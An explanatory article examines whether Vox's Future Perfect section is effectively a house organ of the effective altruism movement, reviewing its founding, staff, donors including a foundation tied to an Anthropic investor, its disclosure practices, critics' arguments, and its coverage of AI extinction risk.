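# The debate over Vox Future Perfect's closeness to effective altruism

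## What Future Perfect is, and what it would mean to be a movement's house organ

Future Perfect is a section of the American news site Vox. It opened on 15 October 2018 to cover the world from the perspective of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, then act on their conclusions. Philanthropists have funded part of the section's work. Critics say the section works as the movement's own publication and spreads its fear of an AI catastrophe. The section's staff reply that they share the movement's questions but answer to no one in it.

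Effective altruism owes much to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that people in rich countries should give far more to the world's poor and should care where the money goes. Its adherents compare charities by what each dollar achieves. GiveWell, a charity evaluator at the centre of the movement, recommends a short list on that basis, and programmes against malaria have long been near the top. Effective altruists also work to end factory farming and to reduce existential risks, the dangers that could cause human extinction or an equally irreversible catastrophe. They most often discuss the risks from advanced AI and engineered pandemics. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) explained that the movement treats choosing a career as at least as important as choosing a charity, and urges people who could earn a great deal to "earn to give".

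Effective altruists' interest in extinction risk comes largely from longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are a key moral priority, or the most important one. If future people matter as much as people alive today and may vastly outnumber them, slightly reducing the chance of extinction could outweigh a large benefit today. Plenty of effective altruists reject that conclusion and keep giving to malaria charities. The movement has no single leadership; it consists of organisations such as GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a few very large donors, and thousands of people who call themselves effective altruists. Anyone who claims that the movement controls a publication therefore has to specify which of these people or organisations controls it.

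### The launch

In *Future Perfect*, an October 2019 talk, Kelsey Piper, who had been writing for the section for a year, traced the idea for it to an old argument between the journalists Dylan Matthews and Ezra Klein. When both worked at the Washington Post, Matthews would ask whether the Senate procedure they were covering was really important, and Klein would answer that a newspaper that chose stories by importance would write only about malaria. Klein later co-founded Vox, and Matthews joined him there. When the Rockefeller Foundation offered Vox a grant for journalism that stepped back from the news cycle, the two took the opportunity to start Future Perfect.

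Matthews led the new section with Elbert Ventura, Vox's senior policy editor, according to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox’s new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018). Matthews, Piper and Abby Higgins wrote for it, Byrd Pinkerton produced a weekly podcast, and Sammy Fries ran a twice-weekly newsletter. Matthews told Nieman Lab that ordinary news sections gave little room to some subjects that greatly affect people, and that "the lens of effective altruism was a good way to get at this". The first day's pieces included an interview with Bill Gates and an article on epidemics by Ron Klain, who had run the Obama administration's Ebola response.

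In its first year the section covered cash transfers, microfinance, factory farms, plant-based meat, biosecurity, AI and the replication crisis, the discovery that researchers could not reproduce many published scientific findings. The writers together published three or four articles a week. Piper estimated that about 10,000 people read nearly everything, while an article on the backlash against plant-based meat reached 2.5 million in a few days. The team grew slowly. Sigal Samuel came from The Atlantic in early 2019, and by August 2022 the team had nine people, according to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

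### What would make it a house organ

A house organ is a publication that an organisation or movement runs, or in effect controls, to serve its own ends. Examples include airline and alumni magazines and the publications of unions, churches and political parties. Their intended readers may be insiders or the public. A publication that started informally can still be a house organ. Workers founded some of the early factory magazines, and their employers began to support them only later.

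Several other kinds of publication resemble a house organ. A trade paper serves the people in a field, but an outsider usually owns it, and its readers value it partly for news that the leading firms would rather keep quiet. A newspaper's sports writers assume that sport matters, and may all be fans, but they don't take orders from a league. Advocacy journalists argue openly for a cause, but their editors may belong to no organisation and may disagree with all of them. Journalism through a lens means choosing stories by a particular standard. Writers using the EA lens choose subjects by their importance, as effective altruists judge it, but don't speak for the movement. This is close to advocacy, because a writer who ranks factory farming among the world's gravest problems has already taken a side about animals.

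Five facts help to distinguish a house organ from similar publications: who controls it, who pays for it, who staffs it, what it is for, and whether it will publish things that harm the movement's interests. Control matters most because it is part of the definition. The other four are evidence of control that nobody has written down. The last is probably the best evidence, because even a house organ with lively writers and outside readers can't risk damaging its owner.

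"House organ" summarizes several complaints about Future Perfect, over its funding, staff, coverage of AI and loyalty, more than it quotes any one critic. People with no complaint also link Future Perfect to the movement, in milder terms. A Daily Herald feature on the spread of effective altruism listed Vox having "started an EA section" among the signs of the movement's success. One admirer inside the movement has described Future Perfect as more or less a set of articles about effective altruism on a news site.

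The movement has never formally controlled Future Perfect. Vox Media owned Vox when the section launched, and Vox's ethics page (2018) promised the company's newsrooms "complete editorial independence". In 2026 the site passed to Lupa Systems, James Murdoch's investment company, which soon afterwards laid off four employees and narrowed the site's focus, according to a digest of Reuters reporting in Agility PR Solutions' *August 2026, Vox cuts jobs in first restructuring since James Murdoch’s takeover* (2026). Since the owner has the power to make such changes, the charge that Future Perfect is a house organ has to rest on the words "in effect" and on what people at the section have wanted it to do.

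### What the section is for

Piper announced the launch to fellow effective altruists online the same day. "We are not representing EA, the movement," she wrote. The section would look at the world through an EA lens, but its mix of subjects would probably differ from the priorities of people deep in the movement. In the same post, she described how the section might affect effective altruism. It could bring the movement's causes to Vox's large and sympathetic audience, and teach people already involved, some of whom, Piper had found, still did not understand the case for worrying about AI. It might also lead to "substantial growth of the EA movement", about which she had mixed feelings. More people would bring more money and talent, but the ideas might be diluted, and newcomers might follow career advice that no longer suited a bigger movement.

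There is no contradiction here, but a critic can fairly point out that Piper denied only that Vox spoke for effective altruists. She did not deny that it might recruit new ones, and recruiting outsiders while instructing insiders is much of what a house organ does. On the other hand, she was a newly hired staff writer, not the editor, and she was answering the question her readers were most likely to ask. Her post treated growth as a possible result with drawbacks, not as a goal that Vox had set.

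She made the same distinction four months later on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that gives career advice. "We're not an effective altruist outlet," she said in Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things*, explaining that the section would also cover topics that were not good priorities for the movement. In the same answer, she said she had joined "for EA reasons", because she thought the job was one of the best ways she could improve the world.

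Piper gave the fullest statement of the staff's position in an October 2019 talk at a conference of effective altruists. "I'm an effective altruist, Dylan's an effective altruist, Ezra's an effective altruist," she told the audience, adding that they were doing the work because they thought it could do a lot of good. But they did not want Vox to serve as an outlet for EA organisations or the EA community, and so Future Perfect "is not an EA project". She said that good journalism came first at Vox, and that the good an article might do was one consideration among many. Vox did not want to call the section anything like "Effective Altruism Vox" because it was a journalistic venture. She thought the movement did not want such a name either, since readers would then blame effective altruism for the section's mistakes. Piper admitted that many people made the connection anyway.

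She also said that Vox wanted any intelligent newcomer to be able to follow every article, whereas an EA trade publication would report in depth on who had been appointed to chair which EA organisation, for readers who already knew the background. She preferred to compare Future Perfect with sports journalism. Just as sports writers assume that their readers care about sport, Future Perfect's writers assume that theirs care about the most important questions in the world.

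The comparison with a sports section works up to a point. A reporter can cover malaria for years without serving any organisation's interests. But a sports desk does not rely on a league to decide what counts as sport, while the judgment that malaria, factory farming and rogue AI all belong at the top of the world's problems is distinctive of effective altruism. Future Perfect adopted part of the movement's answer along with its question. It is therefore less neutral than a sports section, though that does not mean the movement owns it.

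Piper's way of measuring success raises a similar doubt. She had asked GiveWell about donors who named Vox as their reason for giving, and their donations came to roughly $250,000 for 2018. She thought the figure might be too low because some people give directly to the charities GiveWell recommends and others leave the question blank. She also warned against crediting all of it to Future Perfect, which had existed for less than three months of that year, though these included November and December, when most donors give. She said the 2019 figures would be more decisive. The figure also doesn't account for donors who cited Vox but might have given the money anyway.

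Few sports editors count ticket sales as a point in their favour, but Piper said that if, five years on, some people at the conference had come because of Future Perfect, that would make "a really great case" for its value. She was speaking to an audience of effective altruists about what might interest them, and she said that Vox did not necessarily decide its coverage by such questions. Still, at least one of the founding writers hoped that the section would bring the movement donors and members. The critics therefore have part of a case about the section's purpose. It served some of the movement's goals, as people who worked there wanted, though it was part of a company with goals of its own.

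Vox's descriptions of the section have since become less explicit about the connection. In 2024, Vox's author page for *Kelsey Piper* still called Future Perfect the site's "effective-altruism-inspired section on the world's biggest challenges". A year later, the page for *Dylan Matthews* referred only to "people and institutions trying to do the most good for the world they can". The account of the founding in Vox's *The 2025 Future Perfect 25* (2025) opens with the question of what to write about if importance were the only instruction, and does not name the movement. Vox Media's 2026 job advertisement, *Editorial Director*, lists "Philanthropy, altruism, and the institutions that shape giving" among the section's subjects, which makes altruism a topic for it to report on.

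The difference in wording doesn't show whether the section itself changed. The two author pages may have differed all along, and the podcast's launch blurb, Vox's *Introducing Future Perfect*, promised ways to save lives, reform prisons and fight global warming but did not mention effective altruism. The wording may reflect a real change in the section, or only a wish to avoid a name damaged by the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, whose founder was the movement's best-known donor.

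### Who has staffed it

The founding writers had been active in the movement themselves. Piper founded and ran Stanford's effective altruism group as a student, and led the writing team at Triplebyte, a recruiting company, before joining Vox. Matthews came across Singer's book *The Life You Can Save* "at a formative age", according to *Musings with Dylan Matthews*, a podcast episode from the charity named after the book. He gave a kidney to a stranger in 2016. Both had joined Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities.

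Those pledges put the writers in an unusual position, because Vox staff generally refrain from donating to causes that could compromise their coverage. Future Perfect's own ethics statement, on senior editor Bryan Walsh's Vox author page, says that the section may cover organisations to which its writers have given money, and that this does not affect its independence. The two policies can be reconciled, since the general rule leaves room for judgment about which gifts would compromise coverage. But a political reporter who gave a tenth of her salary to candidates would not get the same latitude.

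Shared belief largely explains the choice of subjects. Piper found many of her stories by reading the EA Forum, and she invited effective altruists to email her with ideas. Writers who move in the same circle tend to find the same things interesting and the same objections weak, without being told to. But shared belief doesn't show that the movement controls the coverage. That would require someone in the movement who could get a story published, changed or killed, and the routine Piper described to Wiblin and Harris included no such person. Most days she sent her editor at Vox about three ideas, and he picked one or two.

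A critic may answer that a movement has no need to give orders to people who already agree with it. That is true, and it is the best argument for using the label loosely. But any writer committed to a cause would then count as its house organ, and a socialist columnist would count as a party newspaper. The argument also works only if belief in effective altruism and loyalty to EA organisations always lead to the same coverage. Someone who sincerely wants charity money to do the most good has a strong motive to report that an EA charity is wasting it.

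The founding writers have since left. Piper is now a staff writer at The Argument, a magazine where she has written at length about how American states teach children to read. Matthews went to the movement's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away most of their fortune. According to his staff page there, he joined in December 2025 as an associate program officer for its Abundance and Growth Fund. Coefficient Giving says he leads its work on state capacity, among other areas.

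His move shows how close the section is to the movement's institutions. Critics can reasonably worry about incentives, since a journalist who may one day want a job at a foundation has a reason to go easy on it. To substantiate that worry in his case, they would need evidence beyond the job itself that he was already seeking the post while he covered the funder, or that his coverage of it softened. He had spent more than a decade at Vox, his interests in economic policy and philanthropy were on public record, and journalists in most fields leave for institutions they cover.

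The people now in charge have more conventional backgrounds, as far as is known. In *imagine a world without trump*, a 2026 Vox newsletter, Katherine Courage signed as deputy editor of Future Perfect and named Bryan Walsh as Vox's senior editorial director. Vox says Walsh spent 15 years at Time magazine and also worked at Axios, though he wrote a 2019 book about existential risks, including AI. In 2026 Vox Media advertised for an editorial director to oversee the Future Perfect team, the site's climate and health writers, and a podcast on ideas. That puts the section under the same manager as ordinary Vox desks. The staff has also changed, so a critic who wants to argue from its convictions has to make the case about the current staff.

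## Who paid for Future Perfect, and how its disclosures were judged

Future Perfect has depended on outside donors for part of its budget since it launched. The owner of a house organ usually funds it, so it matters who these donors were and what they stood to gain.

Future Perfect's first funding came from outside the effective altruism movement. The Rockefeller Foundation gave Vox $380,000 over 14 months to launch the section, according to Nieman Lab. Matt Herrick, the foundation's spokesperson, said that people and organisations with new wealth were making big bets on reducing poverty, and that Vox would explore what those efforts achieved. The grant paid for several new writers, an editor and a social media manager, and it let Matthews leave the politics beat. Rockefeller did not renew the grant. Piper said in her October 2019 talk that the foundation wasn't very unhappy with the section,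 but that funding it had been a stretch beyond its normal giving.

The major donors who followed all had ties to effective altruism. The EA Forum lists James McClave (2020), Animal Charity Evaluators (2020–2021) and the BEMC Foundation (2021–2023), but not the amounts they gave. McClave works at Jane Street, a Manhattan trading firm, and Vox has described him as an effective altruist. Animal Charity Evaluators assesses animal charities, roughly as GiveWell assesses charities that help the world's poor. The BEMC Foundation is a private foundation whose officers are McClave and his wife, Emily Berger, who also works at Jane Street. *One of the top donors to a pro-Biden dark-money group* (Tolan, 2024), a CNN report, says the foundation had given Future Perfect about $2.5 million, more than six times the Rockefeller grant. The last donor to join them was Building a Stronger Future, the family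 foundation of FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, which awarded the section $200,000 in 2022.

In the same 2019 talk, Piper said the section would probably not take money directly from the Centre for Effective Altruism or Open Philanthropy, because such a grant would make it harder for readers, "and possibly us", to feel that the writers were free to say what they thought. She was open to other donors who cared about the section for EA reasons. Neither organisation was among the later donors, so Vox seems to have kept to this. But her concern applies to other donors too. Future Perfect reports on factory farming and on the groups that fight it, and Animal Charity Evaluators recommends some of those groups to donors. A reader could wonder whether the section would feel free to criticise those recommendations while the evaluator was helping to fund it. The same doubt applies to any donor who supplies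 a large share of the budget.

Piper also said that other departments at Vox had targets for page views, while Future Perfect did not need a certain number to survive. Without grants, she said, Vox would probably have kept the writers but moved them towards subjects that drew more readers, such as AI and plant-based meat. Articles on global health rarely reached beyond the section's regular readers. In 2019, then, the grants made it easier to keep publishing articles on malaria, and relying on advertising would have led to more articles about AI. This counts against the view that donors paid Future Perfect to write about AI, though Piper was speaking before the section's largest known donor had invested in an AI company.

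### The Bankman-Fried grant

Building a Stronger Future made its award in August 2022, according to InfluenceWatch, the conservative Capital Research Center's directory of advocacy groups and their donors. The $200,000 was for a reporting project, planned for 2023, on technological bottlenecks to human progress. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, and federal prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried with fraud the next month.

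Vox put the project on hold. A Vox Media spokesperson told CNN's media newsletter that the project had spent $14,000 before Bankman-Fried resigned from FTX. (InfluenceWatch quotes the word "suspended", presumably a mistake for "spent", since the spokesperson then mentioned a balance.) Future Perfect intended to hand over the remaining $186,000 "if and when a restitution fund is created". Vox does not appear to have announced since whether it paid.

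ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom, had a bigger problem of the same kind. It had received the first $1.6 million of a three-year, $5 million grant for reporting on pandemics and biosecurity. On 20 December 2022 its leaders told staff that they would return the money. They moved it to a separate account and informed FTX's bankruptcy lawyers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2022). Eleven months later ProPublica (2022) added a note to its announcement of the grant, reporting an agreement with the group of FTX companies collecting money for customers.

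Vox's promise was weaker because it depended on a fund that didn't yet exist. FTX's managers in bankruptcy had already set out a way for recipients to return money, and effective altruists with FTX grants were discussing it in an EA Forum thread called *Process for returning FTX funds announced*. Vox may well have used that process, or a later one, without saying so, and $186,000 is a small sum in a bankruptcy worth billions. Still, a newsroom that makes a public promise about tainted money should report publicly that it has kept it. The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, behaved worse. It had not disclosed Bankman-Fried's investment in it until the news came out that December, and Axios reported that The Block had no plans to return the money.

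Some later accounts exaggerate the grant's importance. The New York Post's *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* (2026) described it as part of Future Perfect's "seed money", but the section was nearly four years old when the grant was awarded.

### The tie to Anthropic

McClave's money raises a harder problem because Future Perfect often writes about Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, in which he invested. Tolan reported that McclaveMcClave took part in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds, in 2021 and 2022. Bankman-Fried led the second, worth $580 million, according to the EA Forum. For a few months in 2022, two of Future Perfect's donors were therefore investors in Anthropic.

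McClave was already supporting Future Perfect in 2020, before Anthropic existed, so he can't have started giving to win the company good press. But he and his wife kept giving after he bought his stake in Anthropic. From then on, the section's largest known donor had a financial interest in the company's public image.

Vox had told its readers about the connection a year before CNN reported it. Its 2023 coverage of Anthropic named McClave among the investors and said that his foundation partly funded Future Perfect and that Bankman-Fried's foundation had awarded a grant, since paused. CNN added the amount, $2.5 million. Tolan was writing about political money, in particular $7.2 million that another non-profit controlled by the couple had given to a group supporting Joe Biden, and he mentioned the Future Perfect funding only in the last paragraph. The couple declined to comment.

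It is less clear whether Vox disclosed McClave's support promptly. Future Perfect was writing about Anthropic as early as 28 May 2021, when Piper's newsletter covered the company's first funding round; the EA Forum cites the newsletter as a source on who took part. Vox was prompt if the section told readers about McClave's support then, but if it first did so in its 2023 coverage, readers went without the disclosure for more than two years, while Anthropic was still little known.

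By January 2026 the wording had changed. In an interview with an Anthropic employee, Vox disclosed that some of Future Perfect's money came from the BEMC Foundation, whose main backer was "also an early investor in Anthropic". It added, "They don't have editorial input into our content." The notice was prominent, right after the opening paragraph, and specific about the conflict. But it no longer named McClave, and it gave no sum. Readers also couldn't tell from "early investor" whether he still owned shares, which by 2026 would have been worth many times what he paid.

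### Bender and Hanna's reading

Three months later, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, read that interview aloud and harshly criticized it before an audience in Brooklyn. They were recording *LIVE* (Hanna and Bender, 2026), a 30 April 2026 episode of their podcast, which ridicules exaggerated claims about AI. The interview was Sigal Samuel's conversation with Amanda Askell, the philosopher who wrote most of the document that sets out Claude's character and values. People at Anthropic came to call that document the "soul doc".

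Hanna introduced Future Perfect as Vox's "Effective Altruist thing". She read the disclosure aloud, said "Sure", and went on to the next sentence. The tone was plainly sceptical, but the hosts attacked the journalism, and neither offered an argument about the funding or came back to it.

Bender was angry, first, that Samuel had treated asking a chatbot about a mental health problem as normal. She thinks people should do the opposite. She was also dismayed that Samuel had talked to Claude before the interview, passed on its question about whether Askell was proud of it, and printed Claude's response to Askell's answer. To Bender, this showed that the section had "no distance from Anthropic" and was "living in the same fictional world". Later she complained that Askell had thought aloud, with few finished answers, and that Samuel had found this interesting enough to publish.

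The hosts had as many objections to Askell's answers. Samuel had asked whether the document instilled values in Claude or only shaped the kind of soul it pretended to have. Askell replied that she wanted "more and better science" on the question, and that for now she looked at whether Claude's answers showed more nuance. Bender and Hanna mocked this as a research method. Askell also described Claude as deeply human because it had learned from human writing. Bender replied that a language model has only information about which bits of words occur next to each other, and that this contains nothing about what it is to be human.

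Both hosts hated the comparison between training Claude and raising a child. Hanna, drawing on the scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann, argued that it makes the chatbot seem innocent when it produces something racist or explains how to build a bomb. They also criticized Askell's reason for limited public consultation, which was that it would be unfair to burden people who have little time. Hanna pointed out that companies have established ways of consulting the public. Bender added that no consultation is responsible unless people can reject the product altogether.

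Samuel had asked Askell several difficult questions. She asked whether using a senior Anthropic employee as Claude's role model would concentrate too much power in the company. She also asked who had the right to write the document, and why two of its 15 outside reviewers were Catholic clergy. She raised the danger that people would defer too much to an AI they thought of as a person. Bender gave her some credit for wondering whether it made sense to speak of what Claude "organically wants to become", saying, "You almost had it, Samuel."

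In the interview, Samuel criticized Anthropic's choices but accepted much of the company's way of talking about Claude. Bender and Hanna reject that way of talking entirely, so no amount of tough questioning that accepted it would have satisfied them. The BEMC money isn't needed to explain why Samuel accepted it. Hanna herself described the interview as part of a publicity campaign that Anthropic ran that January, which also led to an article in the Wall Street Journal, a newspaper with quite different owners and income. A shared interest in the moral status of machines is at least as likely an explanation as a donor's shares. The section may still have been too close to Anthropic, but this episode contains no evidence that funding was the cause.

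### OpenAI and Vox's rules

In 2024 Vox Media, which then owned Vox, also signed a commercial deal letting Anthropic's main rival, ChatGPT maker OpenAI, use its journalism. Citizen Portal, a civic news site, grouped Vox Media with the Associated Press among publishers that chose to earn money from OpenAI, while the New York Times sued the company for copyright infringement. Vox's articles on AI have since carried a notice that Vox Media is one of several publishers with such agreements and that its reporting remains independent.

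The two financial ties could bias Future Perfect's AI coverage in opposite directions, so income alone can't easily explain that coverage. The BEMC grants were the more direct tie because they paid for the section itself. OpenAI's payments went to a large media company, and a writer at Future Perfect might never notice them.

Vox (2026) promises in its ethics rules to disclose when it writes about a company with which it has a "current grant funding or investment relationship". Read literally, this rule covers neither tie. One of Anthropic's investors has given Future Perfect a grant through a foundation, but Anthropic itself has not, and a licensing deal is neither a grant nor an investment. Both notices seem to rest on a looser rule, under which Vox discloses conflicts of interest "when editorially appropriate". Future Perfect has therefore disclosed more than the specific rule requires,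 but readers are relying on the judgment of editors, who could drop the notices without breaking the specific rule. Because that rule covers only "current" relationships, it also doesn't require Vox to disclose past donors.

Vox answers the larger worry by saying that it keeps fundraising and editing separate. In the same rules, it says it accepts money from foundations and individuals on the understanding that this "does not affect Vox's editorial independence". It also promises that no funder will ever have an article removed. The line about editorial input in the Anthropic notice applies the same assurance to a particular case.

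### Whether disclosure is enough

In December 2025 Vox opened another section, on economic growth, paid for by the foundation of the billionaire John Arnold, who also sits on the board of Meta. In *How Vox's new Silicon Valley-funded 'Abundance' vertical aligns with Silicon Valley's political priorities* (2025), written for The Real News Network and carried by Radio Free, Adam Johnson credited Vox with naming the funder under every article but argued that this wasn't enough, because readers did not learn what Arnold and Meta stood to gain. Meta needs enormous amounts of electricity for its data centres, and the new section argued for building more energy capacity. The Anthropic notice does fairly well by Johnson's standard, since it mentions the investment as well as the foundation.

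Future Perfect's arrangement also resembles that of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays early-career reporters to work in other organisations' newsrooms. Its hosts have included Time, Bloomberg and The Verge, another Vox Media site. Its largest donor is Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. In the autumn of 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. One of those non-profits, the Future of Life Institute, helps to fund Tarbell. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC, which then quietly added a disclosure.

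NBC published its notice too late, only after the subject of the story had objected. Nobody showed that the story was wrong. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of responding to its findings, and that Tarbell never directs coverage. Tani accepted that the fellows had editorial independence and had produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic. He still thought that, with trust in the media so low, editors might "think twice" before hosting journalists paid by a group with a point of view. His own outlet, Semafor, had briefly hosted a fellow. He asked a leading thinker on media ethics for a verdict, but the person declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

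The New York Post's coverage in May 2026 was much less careful. It described the movement as a cult that had "embedded" more than 80 journalists, and asserted without figures that they frequently endorse Anthropic. In a reply titled *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece*, a supporter of the movement pointed out that Tarbell's funding was already public, and compared the alarm to worrying that some reporters are vegetarians or Mormons. The comparison ignores funding, since no vegetarian foundation pays those reporters' salaries. The Washington Examiner's evidence about content is thin too. Its reviewers found that the 2025 fellows wrote often about AI safety and regulation, but the topics they listed included deepfakes, bigotry in AI models, chatbots and self-harm, and the energy use of data centres. Researchers who dislike effective altruism also write about these topics.

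By Piper's 2019 standard, Tarbell is closer to the movement than Future Perfect is. It is funded by the foundation whose money she said Vox would probably refuse, and it chooses the reporters, whereas Vox hires its own. But losing one fellow would hardly affect a newsroom the size of Bloomberg's, while grants have supported Future Perfect as a whole. Ezra Klein defended this sort of arrangement on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2021, saying he liked "trying to build institutions inside institutions". The New York Post quoted the remark against him.

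None of these critics gives an example of a donor changing a Future Perfect article. A rule against editorial input addresses only that kind of influence, even if Vox follows it perfectly. Donors also decide whether to renew their funding, and editors know roughly what their donors care about before anyone drafts a story. Disclosure can make readers aware of that pressure but can't remove it, and readers can't judge from it whether an article would have been tougher with a different funder. The pressure has limits. Future Perfect found other money when Rockefeller left, and Vox had planned to keep the section's writers even if it hadn't.

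## Whether Future Perfect amplified fears of AI catastrophe

Future Perfect's ties to effective altruism would matter most if they distorted its coverage of AI, a subject in which its donors, its writers and the movement all have a stake. Critics of the movement say it has filled the press with an AI doom narrative, meaning coverage of AI that centres on existential risk. Applied to Future Perfect, the charge contains four claims: the section gave the risk of extinction unusual prominence, it did so because its writers were committed to effective altruism, it neglected the harm that AI already does, and it misled its readers as a result.

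A critic needs to establish all four points. A news section might write often about extinction because readers like such articles or because the danger is real, and it might still report fully on biased software.

### What the critics argue

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google fired after she co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, criticised the movement in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). She argued that billionaires close to effective altruism had funded institutes, companies and student groups devoted to preventing an AI apocalypse, and that researchers had followed the money. These donors thought that an AI as capable as a human was probably inevitable, so they set out to create a benevolent one. By her account, OpenAI began with that mission, and its release of GPT-3 started a race to build ever larger models,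 which produced hateful text and disinformation. Anthropic had by then raised $704 million, which Gebru said came mostly from effective altruist billionaires. In her view, people who feared a hypothetical catastrophe were causing real harm, much of it to marginalised groups.

Gebru does not mention Vox. Her complaint is about what researchers build, and it applies to journalism only if respectful articles about extinction help AI companies look responsible and raise money. That is plausible, but she doesn't argue for it.

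Émile Torres, a philosopher who came to oppose the movement after years of contact with its researchers, wrote about its public relations in *Selling "longtermism"* (2022). Torres described how the philosopher William MacAskill weighed two definitions of longtermism. The stronger one holds that the long-run future should be people's main concern. MacAskill thought this was probably right but preferred a weaker definition, partly because more of the public would find it attractive. Torres also quoted a researcher who advised effective altruists to "reach good communicators and thought leaders early and get them onside". Torres lists the New York Times, the New Yorker, the Guardian, the BBC and Time as outlets that carried the resulting publicity, but does not list Vox.

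The advice about communicators still fits Future Perfect uncomfortably well, since Klein and Matthews were sympathetic and had large audiences. But they started the section themselves, without having to be recruited, and with money from a foundation outside the movement.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, comes closer to criticizing journalism. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she complained that reporters quote warnings of catastrophe without mentioning the two movements that promote them, effective altruism and rationalism. Rationalism is an online community that tries to correct errors in human reasoning, and it has worried about AI for longer. She wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for that person's work. She does not accuse Future Perfect of this failing, and she quotes Piper as a source on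 how much the two movements overlap.

Weiss-Blatt also argues, in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, that effective altruism's leaders cared mainly about AI from the beginning and talked in public about global poverty causes such as malaria because these attracted donors and recruits. She draws on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman and on old forum posts, some of which are damaging. In one from 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that even supporters of AI risk charities like himself agreed that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". But her conclusion that the founders planned to mislead people from day one goes further than her evidence. By her own account, the movement's main funder openly made AI safety a priority in 2016, and a 2019 guide for effective altruists warned them against a bait and switch and told them to mention a wide range of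 causes.

This article does not mention Vox either, and its argument fits poorly with the charge against Future Perfect, because a section that followed Alexander's advice would have covered malaria and avoided AI. Piper published *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence* (2018) eighteen days after Future Perfect launched.

Criticism of the section's AI coverage specifically is much more limited. Bender and Hanna's attack on the Askell interview is the most substantial example. On a forum hostile to the rationalists, an anonymous commenter, TinyTimmyTokyo, wrote that Vox had "explicitly founded" the section as a "booster for effective altruism", and advised readers to treat anything by Matthews or Piper as rationalist propaganda. The commenter also wrongly claimed that FTX had largely funded the section, and gave no example of an article that misrepresented AI.

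### How prominent the subject was

Piper's main article on the subject, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2018), appeared on 21 December, when Future Perfect was two months old. It took the reader through nine questions. Piper described how quickly AI systems had improved at playing games, generating images and translating, and explained "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design better AI systems. She acknowledged that it was hard to predict how more sophisticated systems would behave. The opening, which a blog called TheWAY (2018) reposted within a week, cited Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk and said that many AI researchers believed advanced systems "could end all life on earth" if people deployed them carelessly.

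The EA Handbook (2020), effective altruism's introductory course of readings, linked to the article under the heading "Risks from artificial intelligence". The movement was using the article to teach its own members, as Piper had hoped at the launch. This is evidence for the view that Future Perfect served as the movement's in-house publication, though a course organiser can assign an article without having influenced it.

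Piper returned to the theme in *AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating* (2022). These articles show that the section took the risk of extinction seriously, early and repeatedly, but they don't show how much of its work was about that risk. According to the EA Forum, Piper alone had published more than 300 articles by August 2022, on topics that included deworming, cultured meat and electoral reform, but the forum gives no breakdown by topic. There is no published count of the section's articles by theme, so the claim about proportions hasn't been tested.

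Of the latest 25 items in the Future Perfect podcast feed, five are about AI, all from a single series, and nine are about meat and farm animals. This does not suggest a fixation on AI, though a podcast with so few episodes is a poor guide to a section that was publishing several articles a week.

"Unusual prominence" also implies a comparison with other publications, and the result of that comparison depends on the year. In 2018 few general news sites had a writer who regularly explained why AI might kill everyone. By 2023 the subject was widely covered. Weiss-Blatt's examples of excess from that year include a Time cover reading "THE END OF HUMANITY", a Guardian headline about everyone on Earth dropping dead, and a Financial Times essay on "God-like AI". None of these publications had set out to cover the world from an EA perspective.

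### Whether effective altruism was the reason

Piper was interested in AI risk long before she joined Vox. She told the story in Good Robot, a four-part podcast series that Future Perfect made in 2025 with the team behind Unexplainable, Vox's science podcast. The TED AI Show re-released the first episode as *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025), in which Piper recalled that at 15 she read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of rationalism. He had written it partly to draw readers to his blog, LessWrong, where he warned about superintelligent AI. Piper went on to read the blog, tried to persuade her friends that the subject was exciting, and later moved to the Bay Area, where several of her housemates had once posted on LessWrong.

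Her convictions explain the early AI articles better than any donor's influence does, because she held them about eight years before Future Perfect launched and more than a decade before its largest known donor invested in Anthropic.

Reader interest was another motive to cover AI. "AI does pretty well," Piper said of her articles' readership in her 2019 talk. According to Freethink, a Guardian journalist reported in 2023 that a piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on the best cases. Even an editor with no interest in effective altruism would have had good reason to commission articles about AI catastrophe.

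Piper herself was unsure whether publicity about AI was good. At the 2019 conference, she described a simple story about AI, in which technology companies would probably do something stupid and governments should regulate them first. In a more complicated story, any group that built advanced AI, even a government or a non-profit, would face technical problems so hard that rules that seemed cautious might not prevent a bad outcome. If journalists convinced people of the simple story and the complicated one turned out to be true, they might have used up public goodwill and got in the way of a solution.

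Someone who wanted only to spread alarm would not have worried about this. But Piper then asked the effective altruists in the room to email her whenever an article seemed likely to cause problems, because she wanted to be "in tune with the opinions of the EA community." Reporters who consult experts usually ask whether a story is accurate, but Piper was asking members of a movement whether her coverage was good for the world. Her request gives critics better evidence than the grants do that effective altruism influenced how the section wrote about AI, although she made it openly and she and her editor still made the decisions.

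### Good Robot and AI's present harms

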